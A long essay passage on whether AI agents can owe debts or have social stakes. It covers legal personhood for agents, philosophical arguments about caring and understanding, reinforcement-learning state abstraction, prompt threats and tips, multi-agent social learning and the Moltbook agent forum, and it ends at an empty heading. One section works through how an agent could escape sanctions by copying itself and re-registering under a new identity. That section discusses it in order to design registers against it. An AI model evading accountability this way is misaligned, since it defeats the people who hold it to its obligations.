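Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The contract binds the parties who used the software, and the software itself is not a party. This rule covers the order at three in the morning. It counts against Fenoglio's claim that an output has no standing until somebody reads it, but supports his claim that only people (and their companies)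 bear the commitments.

A Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after his trip. The airline suggested that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, rejected that idea, and ordered the airline to pay. The passenger won because the airline had been careless about what it told him, not because the chatbot had made a contract, and small tribunals do not set binding precedents. But the case shows how a company might try to avoid paying by claiming that its machine has legal standing of its own.

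Agents that work for hours without supervision will produce harder cases. An owner may argue that he did not control a particular decision by the agent and could not have foreseen it. If courts accept this argument, the injured party has no one to sue, because the agent isn't a legal person.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for making good any damage they caused. Hundreds of experts in AI and robotics signed an open letter calling the idea inappropriate on technical, ethical and legal grounds. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, later EU proposals dropped it.

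### Ships, rivers and software

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make the most developed case for reviving the idea. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society assigns to something in order to solve a practical problem. A society can assign some of these without the others. An AI system could have the power to make contracts, for example, without having a vote and without anybody deciding whether it is conscious.

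Legal personhood can involve very different rights and duties, as two precedents show. In maritime law, a ship's personhood consists mainly of liabilities. A court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay for harm it has caused, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, though nobody thinks the ship is to blame. The Whanganui River in New Zealand became a legal person in 2017, in recognition of its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people, and its personhood consists mainly of duties that people owe to it.

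Leibo and colleagues are most concerned about AI agents with no identifiable owner. Suppose a man sets up an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, and then dies. Years later the agent causes harm. Lawmakers could require every agent to have an owner, who can alter or sell it, or a guardian, who has a duty to look after it. But owners die, and some will hide. In such cases Leibo and colleagues would have courts treat the agent itself as the defendant. It would need what they call an address, such as an entry in a register, so that people could identify it and make it face the consequences.

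Leibo and colleagues agree with Fenoglio that standing comes from the community and not from anything inside the machine. But Fenoglio thinks talk of machine agency lets people hide their own responsibility, whereas Leibo and colleagues think that in some cases there will be no responsible person to find.

*Tool or Colleague?* opposes the whole approach, and cites the philosopher Mary Midgley, who wrote that we cannot treat something as "both a tool and a colleague". This is too strong as a description of what legal systems have done. Leibo and colleagues point out that Roman law treated slaves as property and still let them run businesses with a fund their owners set aside, called a *peculium*. The example is not a model to follow, but it shows that the law can treat someone as a possession and a trading partner at once.

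The fund also capped what the owner could lose. This seems to me the most serious practical worry about legal personhood for machines. Suppose a firm gives its trading agent $1,000 and the agent causes $5,000 of damage. If only the agent is liable, the victim bears $4,000 of the loss while the firm keeps any profits it has already taken out. Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring enough capital or insurance to cover likely damage, but someone would have to estimate that damage in advance for agents whose behaviour is hard to predict.

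### Punishing a machine or its owner

The comparison with ships has another limit. Although the court names the ship as the defendant, selling it penalises only the owner, who loses an asset. If all sanctions on AI agents worked this way, calling an agent a debtor would be a convenient way of collecting money from somebody else.

A sanction can fall on a machine only if the machine has something of its own to lose. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein that AI systems without property rights have nothing to lose, so the law cannot deter them. If an agent owned its earnings, and its owner could not take them or top them up, a fine would leave the agent worse off even if no human was. The agent could also stand to lose access to a network, or a registration without which nobody would trade with it.

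The machine must also remain the same debtor after the sanction. People cannot easily swap their faces and acquaintances for new ones, but a program can copy itself and register again under another name. Suppose that an agent gains $g$ by defaulting, has a probability $p$ of getting caught, and then loses something worth $L$. If it can get a new identity for a cost $c$, defaulting pays whenever

$$g > p \cdot \min(L, c)$$

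In an invented example, an agent owes Ruth $50 and, if it doesn't pay, has an even chance of getting caught and losing an account worth $400. Its expected loss from not paying is $200, so it is better off paying her. But if it can replace the account with a new identity for $10, the expected loss is only $5, and it is better off keeping the money. Leibo and colleagues therefore want registers that people can check, identities that nobody can transfer, and perhaps a rule that copies inherit the bad reputation of the original.

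Finally, the sanction has to affect the machine's decisions. An agent that never takes future losses into account cannot be deterred by them, whatever it owns. Developers can easily build agents that do, but they can also retrain an agent that misbehaves. Leibo and colleagues count reform among the purposes of sanctions and compare it to corrective feedback in training. This seems to conflate changing how something behaves with holding it accountable. A mechanic who fixes a car's faulty brakes does only the first. Paul, by contrast, knew beforehand that Ruth might refuse to lend to him again, and when she does, he can argue that she is being unfair and can win back her trust by paying. Retraining would be closer to a sanction if the agent could learn the rule in advance and contest the verdict, and if its answer could change the outcome.

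No widely used AI system currently has all of this, so when a language model writes "I'll pay you back on Friday", any resulting debt belongs to a person or a company. But a legislature and some engineers could probably supply most of it, and a machine would then owe money in roughly the sense that a company does. The law doesn't require a company to feel bad about defaulting, and it would not require this of a machine either. The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers don't care about anything, and such a machine might not care about its debts except as costs.

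## How would having nothing at stake shape the world a system perceives?

In his 1979 essay *Understanding Natural Language*, Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." He thought this would stop them from understanding even ordinary stories. If he was right, an AGI with no social stakes would miss much of what happens between people, which would be a worse failure than neglecting its obligations.

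### A rat up a trouser leg

Haugeland tells a story about a friend whose pet white rat usually followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded.

*The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, explains that German has several words for "sheepish", which suggest that somebody is simple, stupid or bashful. To choose the right one for the story, a translator has to see that the incident was embarrassing. Haugeland argued that embarrassment makes sense only to someone with a sense of self that matters to her and that an awkward moment can damage.

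Another of his examples is a fable by Aesop. A farmer's son steps on a snake, which bites and kills him. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake then nearly ruins the farm by biting the animals. The farmer brings it sweetmeats, says they are even, and suggests they become friends. The snake refuses because the farmer will never forget his son and it will never forget its tail. Someone who only compared the losses might agree that they are even, but a reader who has lost somebody will see why the snake refuses.

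Haugeland argues that a reader of the rat story has to understand embarrassment, and that only someone who can feel embarrassed understands it. The second step is doubtful. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990), a reply to a later book of his, objects that Haugeland had not shown that a system must simulate the processes behind such feelings to understand them, and that even if it must, it could simulate those processes without having the feelings. The first objection seems right about many people. A psychiatrist who has never had a panic attack can understand her patients' attacks well enough to treat them. But Haugeland could answer that she has at least been afraid of other things, whereas a computer has never been afraid of anything.

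### Passing the test without caring

Language models can now do much of what Haugeland thought would be hard. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, goes back to the essay with this in mind. Haugeland described four ways in which a reader needs some larger whole to make sense of a part, and Lemelin thinks that today's models cope with three of them:

- A chess move makes sense only in light of the rules and the earlier moves.
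- "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" makes sense only to someone who knows what people do with wet raincoats. ChatGPT correctly takes "it" to mean the raincoat.
- A mystery novel makes sense only to a reader who can hold several possible plots in mind and reread the clues in light of each.

The fourth whole is the reader's own life. Haugeland wrote that only "a being that cares about who it is" can care about guilt or folly, and that only such a being can read. He called this existential holism. Lemelin explains it through the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Heidegger held that a person always has a past she did not choose, things that occupy her now, and a future she is trying to bring about, and that she understands whatever she meets in light of all three.

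A current model would presumably also choose the right German word for "sheepish". If so, Haugeland's test no longer separates readers who care from readers who don't. Lemelin rejects one possible conclusion, which he calls an additive view, that human understanding is what the model has plus a sense of self. On his transformative view, adapted from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, caring changes the whole capacity to understand, so the model and the person are doing different things even when they write the same sentence.

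This makes the claim hard to test, because no translation could count against it. But Lemelin also says that caring about something includes taking responsibility for it, and this should make a visible difference. His example is a biologist who cares about understanding cells correctly. She checks results that don't fit and, in the extreme case, is prepared to give up the theory she built her career on. Haugeland thought such a decision was personal because the scientist risks losing her sense of who she is.

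Having a lot at stake may not help a person see the truth. Scientists with careers invested in a theory have often been slow to abandon it, and a system with nothing invested might find it easier. For a similar reason, judges have to step aside if they stand to gain or lose from a case. A judge still has to care about deciding the case correctly, though, so we need to distinguish caring about how things turn out for oneself from caring about getting them right.

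### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith based his last book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), on something close to this distinction. He divides intelligence into reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, and judgement, which he defines as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that "dispassionate" here means fair and open-minded, and includes caring about the world. Cantwell Smith holds that a system can take something to be an object only if it can get that object right or wrong and the difference matters to the system itself.

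In Cantwell Smith's clearest example, a user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the computer does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another, so it copies the file to the wrong one. Cantwell Smith argues that the computer has no way to distinguish the stick the user meant from whatever is in the slot.

A better program could check the stick's serial number, although a good enough trickster could forge that too. People also fall for such tricks, but a user who finds out will say that this is not the stick she meant, even if the two are physically identical. Cantwell Smith thinks people can keep track of particular things in this way because they have representations and "a vast network of social practices" that hold them to what they meant.

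In social life, most obligations are to particular people. Paul owes fifty dollars to Ruth, not to whoever is sitting at her desk on Friday. A program that pays "the holder of this account" has paid Ruth only if the account is still hers, and somebody has to care whether it is. But that could be Ruth or the bank, so the example doesn't show that the program itself has to care.

It is also unclear how much of Cantwell Smith's account is a theory. Lucy Keer, who reviewed the book in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), could not always tell whether he was describing a specific mechanism or leaving room for a future theory. Cantwell Smith also wanted "judgement" to keep its everyday sense, which includes prudence and even virtue. A system could keep track of individual people and still be foolish or cruel, so it would help to have separate names for these abilities.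 Mitchell is more convinced. She says it is still true that nobody in AI has begun to work out how to build judgement, and her own view is that chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake.

### The world of a tick

Cantwell Smith also thought that the world does not come already divided into objects. The London Review of Books article *Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate* describes how he compared a map of the islands in Georgian Bay, Ontario, with an aerial photograph that also shows the rock under the water. Each island has a clear edge on the map, but in the photograph it is hard to say where an island ends, or even how many there are. Somebody has to draw the lines, and where they draw them depends on what they are trying to do. A sailor, unlike somebody looking for a picnic spot, needs to know about a rock just below the surface.

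The Baltic German biologist Jakob von Uexküll made a similar point about animals in the early twentieth century. He used the word *Umwelt*, German for "environment", to mean the world as a particular animal perceives it and acts in it. His most famous example is the tick. A female tick waits on a twig until she smells butyric acid, which mammals give off, and then lets go. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a patch of skin without much hair and starts to feed. She responds to almost nothing else in the meadow, so she presumably doesn't distinguish a cow from a hiker.

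The American psychologist James Gibson later introduced the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. A chair affords sitting to a creature with the right legs. He also gave the social example of a postbox, which affords posting a letter only to someone who writes letters in a community with a postal service. Social affordances are the opportunities that other people and their institutions provide. For example, Ruth affords a loan to Paul but not to a language model, because she would not accept it as a borrower.

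People can perceive what things offer to others as well as to themselves. A child knows what a postbox is for before she can write, and Collins's imaginary lion could discuss chairs without being able to sit on one. The tick is different because evolution shaped its senses entirely around its own survival and reproduction, which the cow's purposes don't affect. A machine without standing would have a very bare social world if it perceived only its own affordances, the things its surroundings offer it, but whether it is limited in this way should depend on what shaped its perception.

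### When two situations become one

Reinforcement learning provides a way to make this precise. Researchers describe an agent's world as a set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to another state with some probability. There are usually far too many states to treat each one separately, so it helps to merge some of them into classes. Researchers call this state abstraction. Li, Walsh and Littman compared several rules for it in a 2006 paper. Under the strictest rule, two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ can go in the same class if, for every action $a$ and every class $C$,

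$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid s_2,a)$$

Here $R$ is the expected reward and $P$ is the probability of moving to the next state $s'$. Every action must give the same reward in both states and the same chance of ending up in each class. The definition refers to the classes it defines, but they can be found by first grouping states that give the same immediate rewards, then splitting any group whose members lead to different groups, and repeating until no group needs splitting. An agent that ignores the differences within each final group can do as well as one that sees them all.

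Now apply this to a loan. The numbers are invented purely as an illustration. An agent has received $50 from Ruth, either as a loan or as a gift, and can hand over $50 or keep the money. Keeping it saves $50 in both cases. If the money was a loan, however, keeping it is a default, and people stop trusting the agent. It then forfeits $20 a round from the next round on. The agent values each round at 0.9 times the one before, so the default costs it

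$$20 \times (0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots) = 20 \times \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.9} = 180$$

The table shows what each choice is worth to this agent, and to one that has nothing to forfeit.

| | Hand over $50 | Keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| Loan, agent that can lose trust | −50 | −180 |
| Gift, agent that can lose trust | −50 | 0 |
| Loan, agent with nothing to forfeit | −50 | 0 |
| Gift, agent with nothing to forfeit | −50 | 0 |

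The first agent should repay a loan and keep a gift, so it has to tell them apart. Being trusted is worth $20 a round more to it than being distrusted, so formally these are different classes. Keeping a gift leads to the first class and keeping a loan leads to the second, so the loan and the gift also belong to different classes. For the second agent, being trusted is worth no more than being distrusted, so those two states merge, and so do the loan and the gift. Somebody could explain debts to this agent, but if it learned only from its own rewards, nothing would train it to retain the explanation.

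A stake can also be too distant to change what the agent does. If the agent values each round at only 0.7 times the one before, defaulting costs it about $47, and it will keep the money whether it was a loan or a gift. The strict rule still separates the two states, because the losses eventually come. But Li, Walsh and Littman consider a looser rule that merges states whenever the same action is best in both. Under that rule, a very impatient agent may treat loans as gifts even though it has something to lose.

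### Whose rewards count?

The distinctions an agent perceives depend on how it is rewarded, and its rewards need not depend on its own social position. Suppose a bank trains an agent by rewarding it for each unpaid loan it finds. The agent must distinguish loans from gifts, although nobody will ever lend it anything. It does not need a stake of its own to learn this, because the bank has a stake in the loans and rewards the agent accordingly.

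A general system is less likely than a narrow one to miss social distinctions, because an agent that uses one set of categories for many jobs has to distinguish two states if any of those jobs rewards them differently. Sorting parcels doesn't require knowing a loan from a gift, but drafting contracts, advising on tax and settling family quarrels do. An AGI trained on all this work would need most of the distinctions its customers care about, provided that the rewards reflected them. The rewards might not reflect them if a grader was easy to please, or if a mistake caused harm long after training had ended.

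### Why a text predictor keeps loans and gifts apart

The condition is stricter for a text predictor, which can merge two passages without losing accuracy only if each possible continuation is as likely after one as after the other. People who have received a gift write thank-you notes, while people who have taken a loan promise to repay it and may later make excuses. A model that treated gifts and loans alike would predict these texts badly. It would also predict the late-loan stories badly if it ignored the excuses in them.

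The model therefore gets the distinction from people whose money and friendships depended on it. Mitchell criticises language models because they "are handed the world on a silver platter" in the form of text and did not have to work out the categories for themselves. But this also means they can acquire the categories without having stakes of their own, though rare distinctions may still get lost, as with any knowledge in the written record.

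Having nothing at stake can erase social distinctions for an agent that learns only from its own rewards, but not necessarily for a text predictor. Current language models are trained first to predict text and then with rewards. If those rewards didn't depend on whether something was a loan or a gift, a model could learn to act as if there were no difference, though it might still explain the difference correctly if asked.

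### Salience and perspective

A system can know a distinction without giving it the importance that a person would. Suppose Paul asks an assistant to plan his Friday, and his old messages mention the loan. The assistant might fill his day with meetings and never mention Ruth, even though it could answer any question about the debt. Paul, if he is conscientious, has been thinking about the debt since Wednesday. Psychologists call this prominence in his mind "salience".

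*AI's Indifferent Intelligence*, a philosopher's blog post from July 2026, helps to explain why having something at stake would affect what a system perceives. The post describes care as a way of being involved in the world, in which some things matter and others are trivial. It says we discover what we care about partly through "what we cannot help noticing". If this is right, care directs attention before anybody asks a question. A language model's attention depends on what its training made relevant to the text it is given. Most people who ask for a timetable don't want a reminder of their debts, so training may not make debts relevant to that request.

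But developers could make debts salient to a model by rewarding timely reminders. A good secretary remembers her employer's debts without owing the money herself, perhaps because she could lose her job or because she takes pride in her work. So stakes may be the usual source of salience in people, but not the only possible one.

Having nothing at stake may also affect perspective. The philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised he was that shopper. He had known all along that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he knew it was him. Similarly, anyone can truthfully say that Paul owes Ruth fifty dollars, but the debt gives Paul a reason to pay that it doesn't give anyone else.

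A model trained to predict text has learned to write as the lender, the borrower and the judge, and none of these positions is automatically its own. Developers usually train it to speak as an assistant, which gives it a stable "I" in conversation. But when this assistant writes "I owe you an apology", it is a debtor only as far as others treat it as one. Lemelin would probably say that this prevents the model from understanding the sentence. A more cautious conclusion is that the model understands what apologies are but has not yet had one of its own to make.

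### Offering a model a tip

Some users have tried to give language models a stake by describing one in the prompt, such as a tip for a good answer or a threat. In May 2025 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that models tend to do better when people threaten them. Meincke and colleagues tested this idea later that year in a report on prompting, using two sets of difficult questions, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. They found that threats and tips generally had no significant effect on overall performance. A given prompt could noticeably improve or worsen performance on particular questions, but these effects were hard to predict.

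In 2024 Keeling and colleagues told models to score as many points as possible in a simple game, but stipulated that the highest-scoring option would bring a pain penalty, or that a lower-scoring one would bring a pleasure reward. They varied how intense the pain or pleasure was supposed to be. For four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, there was at least one trade-off in which most answers stopped maximising points once the intensity passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain option however mild the pain was supposed to be.

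These models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently. But the main difficulty would remain, because describing a stake to a model does not give it one. The prompt changes what the model reads, but not its rewards or future states. Nobody transfers the tip, whether the answer is right or wrong, and the model usually has no account to receive it.

A threat in the prompt can still change the answer, because people in the training text behave differently when threatened. A model that predicts such text well should sometimes write like a frightened person. The switches that Keeling and colleagues found may show that the models had learned how people trade off pain against other goals, but they don't show that the models felt pain. Threats and tips in a prompt also only describe a stake, so their weak results don't show that a real one would have no effect.

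People also make choices about imaginary money in psychology experiments, where they lose nothing by choosing badly, but they can draw on experience of losing real money. To give a machine a comparable stake, its operators would have to carry out a threatened penalty, such as withdrawing its access to a shared account after a default, and the loss would have to affect its decisions. Some researchers go further and build artificial agents with needs of their own.

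### Arguments from what a model lacks

Haugeland and Cantwell Smith both argue that computers do not understand because they lack something that understanding requires. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever call such reasoning a "game of lacks". *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) defends the opposite view, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. Their list of supposed lacks includes a body, the capacity for pleasure, and wellbeing, meaning that things can go better or worse for the system. Wellbeing is the closest of these to having something at stake.

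People who think language models understand can answer each argument against that view by denying that understanding requires what the model is said to lack, or by denying that the model lacks it. They can also reason in the opposite direction. If ChatGPT evidently understands a question about the capital of France, and understanding requires goals, then ChatGPT must have goals.

They also object to saying that a model is "just" a text predictor, which they compare to saying that a hundred-dollar bill is just dyed linen and cotton. That description is correct, but it leaves out what makes the bill money, which for Searle is mainly people's acceptance of it. Whether understanding also depends on acceptance is part of the dispute.

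Cappelen and Dever's reply is effective against anyone who assumes without argument that understanding requires care. It is less effective against Lemelin, who argues for this claim and would reject their starting point. They treat ChatGPT's understanding of the question as something we observe, whereas he thinks ChatGPT only produces the kind of answer that someone who understood would give. Neither side can persuade the other from its own starting point. But we can ask about perception without settling this disagreement, because even if a model understands loans, we can still ask what it notices when nobody mentions them.

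They also propose the idea of alien content, meaning thoughts that a machine could have but people could not. They imagine aliens with perfect recall and poor social skills, who conclude that humans have no minds because we can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago. That would be unfair to us, and they think we risk being equally unfair to machines if we look only for minds like our own. A system without social stakes might draw different distinctions from ours, rather than just fewer of the same ones.

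Under the rule for merging states, a text predictor has to distinguish a loan in a Victorian novel from a loan in a text message, because almost every word that follows will be different. The style in which the debt is recorded makes no difference to the borrower. If a model's internal classes followed its predictions closely, the model might place a loan and a gift from the same novel nearer to each other than two loans from different centuries.

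## Do artificial agents gain anything by taking part in a society?

A text predictor learns social distinctions from text written by people who lived among others. Some researchers think machines would learn more if they interacted with others themselves. In *Social Neuro AI*, Bolotta and Dumas (2022) criticise AI research for a solipsistic view of intelligence, which explains clever behaviour by what a single agent learns about the world and treats interaction with others as a by-product. They call social interaction the "dark matter" of AI, a phrase borrowed from neuroscience. In their view, children develop the ability to work out what others think, and to justify their own behaviour, by interacting with people.

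Their article is an opinion piece, and much of its evidence comes from animals. They list four kinds of social learning, starting with the simplest:

- In enhancement, an animal turns its attention to whatever another animal attends to. Bees land more often on flowers that they have seen other bees prefer.
- In observational conditioning, it learns what something is worth. Red squirrels open hickory nuts more easily after watching an experienced squirrel than by trial and error.
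- In affordance learning, it learns how something works. Pigeons that saw another bird push a sliding screen to get food pushed the screen more often themselves.
- In imitation, it copies the technique. Most chimpanzees in groups with a trained expert mastered a new way of getting food, and none did so in a group without one.

In each case the learner only has to watch. A bee has no obligations to the bee it follows, which may not know it is being followed. This learning, which biologists call social, requires only recognising patterns, so a machine with no standing in a society could do it too.

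Bolotta and Dumas would probably reply that watching differs from interacting. They cite recordings showing that people's brain activity is different when they take part in an exchange than when they only perceive one. When two people spontaneously imitate each other's hand movements, their brain signals also become synchronised. But the signals might be similar just because both people are doing the same thing at the same time, and the recordings don't show whether either person learned anything that an onlooker would have missed.

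Artificial agents can learn from one another in the laboratory. Bolotta and Dumas describe a 2019 experiment in which Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for having a causal influence on other agents' actions. The agents coordinated and communicated better as a result. Two years later, Lee and colleagues rewarded agents for coordinating their attention with another agent, which made exploration more efficient. In both experiments, the researchers built in the agents' interest in one another by rewarding it.

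Part of the benefit came from easing a problem that only groups of agents have. If each agent can choose between five actions, two agents have 25 possible combinations of actions, and ten agents have nearly ten million. Training a group therefore takes an enormous amount of experience, and anything that helps the agents coordinate reduces the amount needed.

### Why a lone agent stops learning

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, make a more detailed case based on where data comes from. A model trained on a fixed collection of text can learn only what the collection contains. They imagine an algorithm that has studied everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, in which light passing through two narrow openings forms a pattern of stripes. They say it could not have predicted the result.

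This algorithm, though, can't shine a lamp through a card with two slits. A machine that could run its own experiments might discover the stripes on its own. The example shows that a learner needs contact with the world, but not that it needs other agents.

Reinforcement-learning agents gather their own data, but Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that in a small, unchanging world the agents soon settle into a routine. An agent that has found a decent way to collect berries will repeat it, see nothing new and stop improving. Researchers can reward it for curiosity, but then it has to divide its effort between exploring and collecting, and somebody still has to decide what it should be curious about.

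Other agents can disrupt an agent's routine. If a neighbour gets to the berries first, the agent has to find a new approach just to do as well as before, and that approach may disrupt another agent's routine. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues hope this leads to "compounding innovation", in which each discovery creates an opportunity for the next.

### Crowds, rivals and friends

The simplest social mechanism is population pressure. When a place gets crowded, agents that find a neglected resource do well, so agents spread out and try different things. In 2019 Joel Leibo and his colleagues built this into a training method called Malthusian reinforcement learning, in which sub-populations grow or shrink according to how much reward their members collect. This pushes agents out of mediocre habits. The agents arguably have a great deal at stake, but not socially, since nobody has to trust or even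 recognise them.

Arms races give agents opponents of the right strength. Suppose an untrained agent would beat a chess grandmaster once in a billion games. If it is rewarded only for winning, it will have to play about a billion games to get its first reward. Against an equally bad copy of itself, it should win about as often as it loses, so it can start learning at once, and its opponent improves as it does. AlphaZero learned this way. But a contest between two sides eventually stops producing new ideas. As play improves, the strategies worth using shrink to a small set in which each beats some and loses to others, as in rock, paper, scissors. AlphaStar, which approached champion level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, got further by training against several separate pools of opponents, so that it had to cope with different styles of play.

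In the cases so far, no agent has needed to know who any other agent is. In a lasting group this knowledge is useful, because an agent can use it to return favours, form alliances and avoid cheats. Cheats then have a reason to hide what they do, and the others have to get better at detecting it. Humphrey attributed primate intelligence to this contest. It is also the mechanism closest to participation, because it works only if an agent that breaks its word can lose a partner. In 2022 a system that combined this kind of multi-agent training with a language model reached human level at *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate alliances that the rules don't enforce. The system had to make agreements with people and judge which of their promises to believe, though the main thing it could lose by breaking its own word was the game.

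Artificial agents in a society can learn by copying others, which takes less effort than discovering things themselves. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that agents readily learn to follow a better-informed agent through a maze, and they cite work by Ndousse and colleagues showing that agents can also learn this way from experts they have never met, in places they have never seen. However, some agent has to make the discovery first, and if discovery takes a lot of effort and copying takes none, agents may all wait for one another.

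People seem to have escaped this trap through cumulative culture. Language lets each generation start from what earlier generations learned, and institutions such as reputation and pay reward individuals for discovering more. Large language models already benefit from this indirectly. It is less clear whether machines could sustain such a process among themselves, because a model that trains naively on its own output gradually loses the rarer parts of the original data, and copies of one model talking to each other would still be producing that model's output.

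Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that each mechanism has had only partial success and that existing multi-agent algorithms still fail at compounding innovation. They expect a system that combines all the mechanisms to do better, but this is a prediction. Most of the evidence also comes from games and is old by the standards of AI.

*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument about data to language models. It describes a "virtuous cycle" in which models reason, act and interact with one another, and developers then train them on records of this activity. But it adds that people or automatic checks must validate and filter this material. If so, interaction between agents produces more attempts to learn from, but these are useful for training only when something outside the interaction can tell which ones are good.

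### Sharing a battery

Instead of leaving agents to discover that they need one another, designers can make one agent's reward depend on how another is doing. Suppose that two robots run on batteries, and that one of them can pass some of its charge to the other. Giving costs the first robot 5 points of reward and is worth 20 points to the second, whose battery is nearly flat. If the first robot's own reward includes a share $w$ of whatever the second gains or loses, it should give when

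$$20w > 5$$

which means when $w$ is more than a quarter. If $w$ is zero, it will keep its charge even if it can read the other's battery level to the last percent. Knowing that another agent is in trouble gives it no reason to help. (The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the second robot will never return the favour.)

This gives the first robot a stake in how well the second does, and such a design might be very useful. But the stake comes from how somebody designed the reward and doesn't depend on how the second robot treats the first. The first would keep handing over its charge to a partner that never gave any back, whereas Ruth would eventually stop lending to Paul. For anything like a debt to form between them, the robots would also have to keep track of what each had done and be able to withdraw their help.

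### Two million agents on a message board

A much larger public experiment, Moltbook, began in late January 2026. It is a discussion site like Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post. Many of them run on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model work as a personal assistant on a user's computer. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) explains that an agent registers with a digital key, joins communities called "submolts", and gains or loses "karma" as others vote on its writing. According to the home page reproduced in the paper, the site has more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. That is about half a post and four comments per agent, and more than a million of the registered agents cannot have written a post.

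It is also uncertain how many of the authors were machines. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control", in which the security company Wiz reported that an exposed database had revealed millions of keys. Anyone who obtained a key could presumably post as the agent it belonged to. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that the platform's novelty and speed make its data hard to interpret. Meta bought the site in March.

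Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, asked whether living among other agents changes an AI agent. They cite Berger and Luckmann but use a much less demanding definition of socialisation. They count an agent as socialised if sustained interaction changes its observable behaviour beyond the drift that would have happened anyway, even if the agent internalises nothing.

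To measure this, they used a program that turns each post into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. They then took the average vector $c_t$ of all the posts on each day $t$ and compared the averages of different days $i$ and $j$:

$$S(i,j) = \frac{c_i \cdot c_j}{\lVert c_i \rVert\, \lVert c_j \rVert}$$

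A value of 1 means the two averages point in exactly the same direction. After the first burst of activity the values stayed close to 1, so the overall mix of topics on the site changed little. Individual posts remained very different. Li and colleagues describe this as a dynamic equilibrium and note that the agents did not collapse into an echo chamber.

But agents that never read one another's posts could produce the same result. If the same few models write tens of thousands of posts a day on their usual range of subjects, the daily average will barely move. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that the agents form a society.

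Li and colleagues' results on individual agents are more informative. They found "interaction without influence", meaning that agents posted and replied a great deal but ignored the community's feedback and did not adapt to the agents they dealt with. The topics an agent wrote about over time seemed to come from its underlying model or initial instructions. No agent stayed influential for long, and the agents had no shared memory of who mattered.

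*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Li and colleagues. It followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms against others. Both results could be right if the studies measured different things. An agent that reads a thread before replying might copy its tone and format, collect some upvotes, and return to its usual subjects the next day. Feng and colleagues would see this as conformity, while Li and colleagues would see it as inertia. Nobody has shown that this explains the disagreement, though, and both papers describe only the first weeks of the site.

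The votes partly fit this picture. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports a finding by Wang and colleagues that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a far more unequal distribution than in human social and economic systems. But according to Li and colleagues, no agent gained a lasting position from its popular posts, whereas a human author with one popular post would expect readers to look out for the next.

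### Does karma matter to an agent?

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether posting on Moltbook is social or "largely an as-if performance". One way to judge this is by what an agent could lose there. Suppose one agent promises another code in return for help and then doesn't deliver. The others can vote it down, and if Feng and colleagues are right, this may change what it writes next. In that respect karma already works better than a threat in a prompt, because other agents really can take it away.

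An agent that loses karma on Moltbook loses nothing elsewhere. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners* compares Moltbook to a forum that software developers visit alongside their jobs, since most of the agents have other work as assistants or coding tools. A future employer may see that a developer behaved badly on such a forum, but an agent's owner is unlikely to dismiss it for having low karma, and an owner who minds can presumably register it again. Agents would have a serious stake in karma only if they needed it to get work, credit or access to other services.

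Agents might also come to treat karma as a currency among themselves. Whether it would then be money depends on whether their behaviour amounts to accepting it. Jelinek, Glauner and colleagues (2026), in *The Post-Turing Condition*, would say that it doesn't. They expect agents eventually to coordinate with little human help, a condition they call "synthetic sociality". But they deny that this would produce real meaning, which they think arises only when subjects share a world and can go on disagreeing about it. This conclusion follows rather quickly from their definition, which already includes a human subject. Their practical worry, which doesn't depend on that definition, is that if agents settled among themselves what counted as a valid payment, people could be bound by arrangements they couldn't contest.

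### Checked answers and imaginary colleagues

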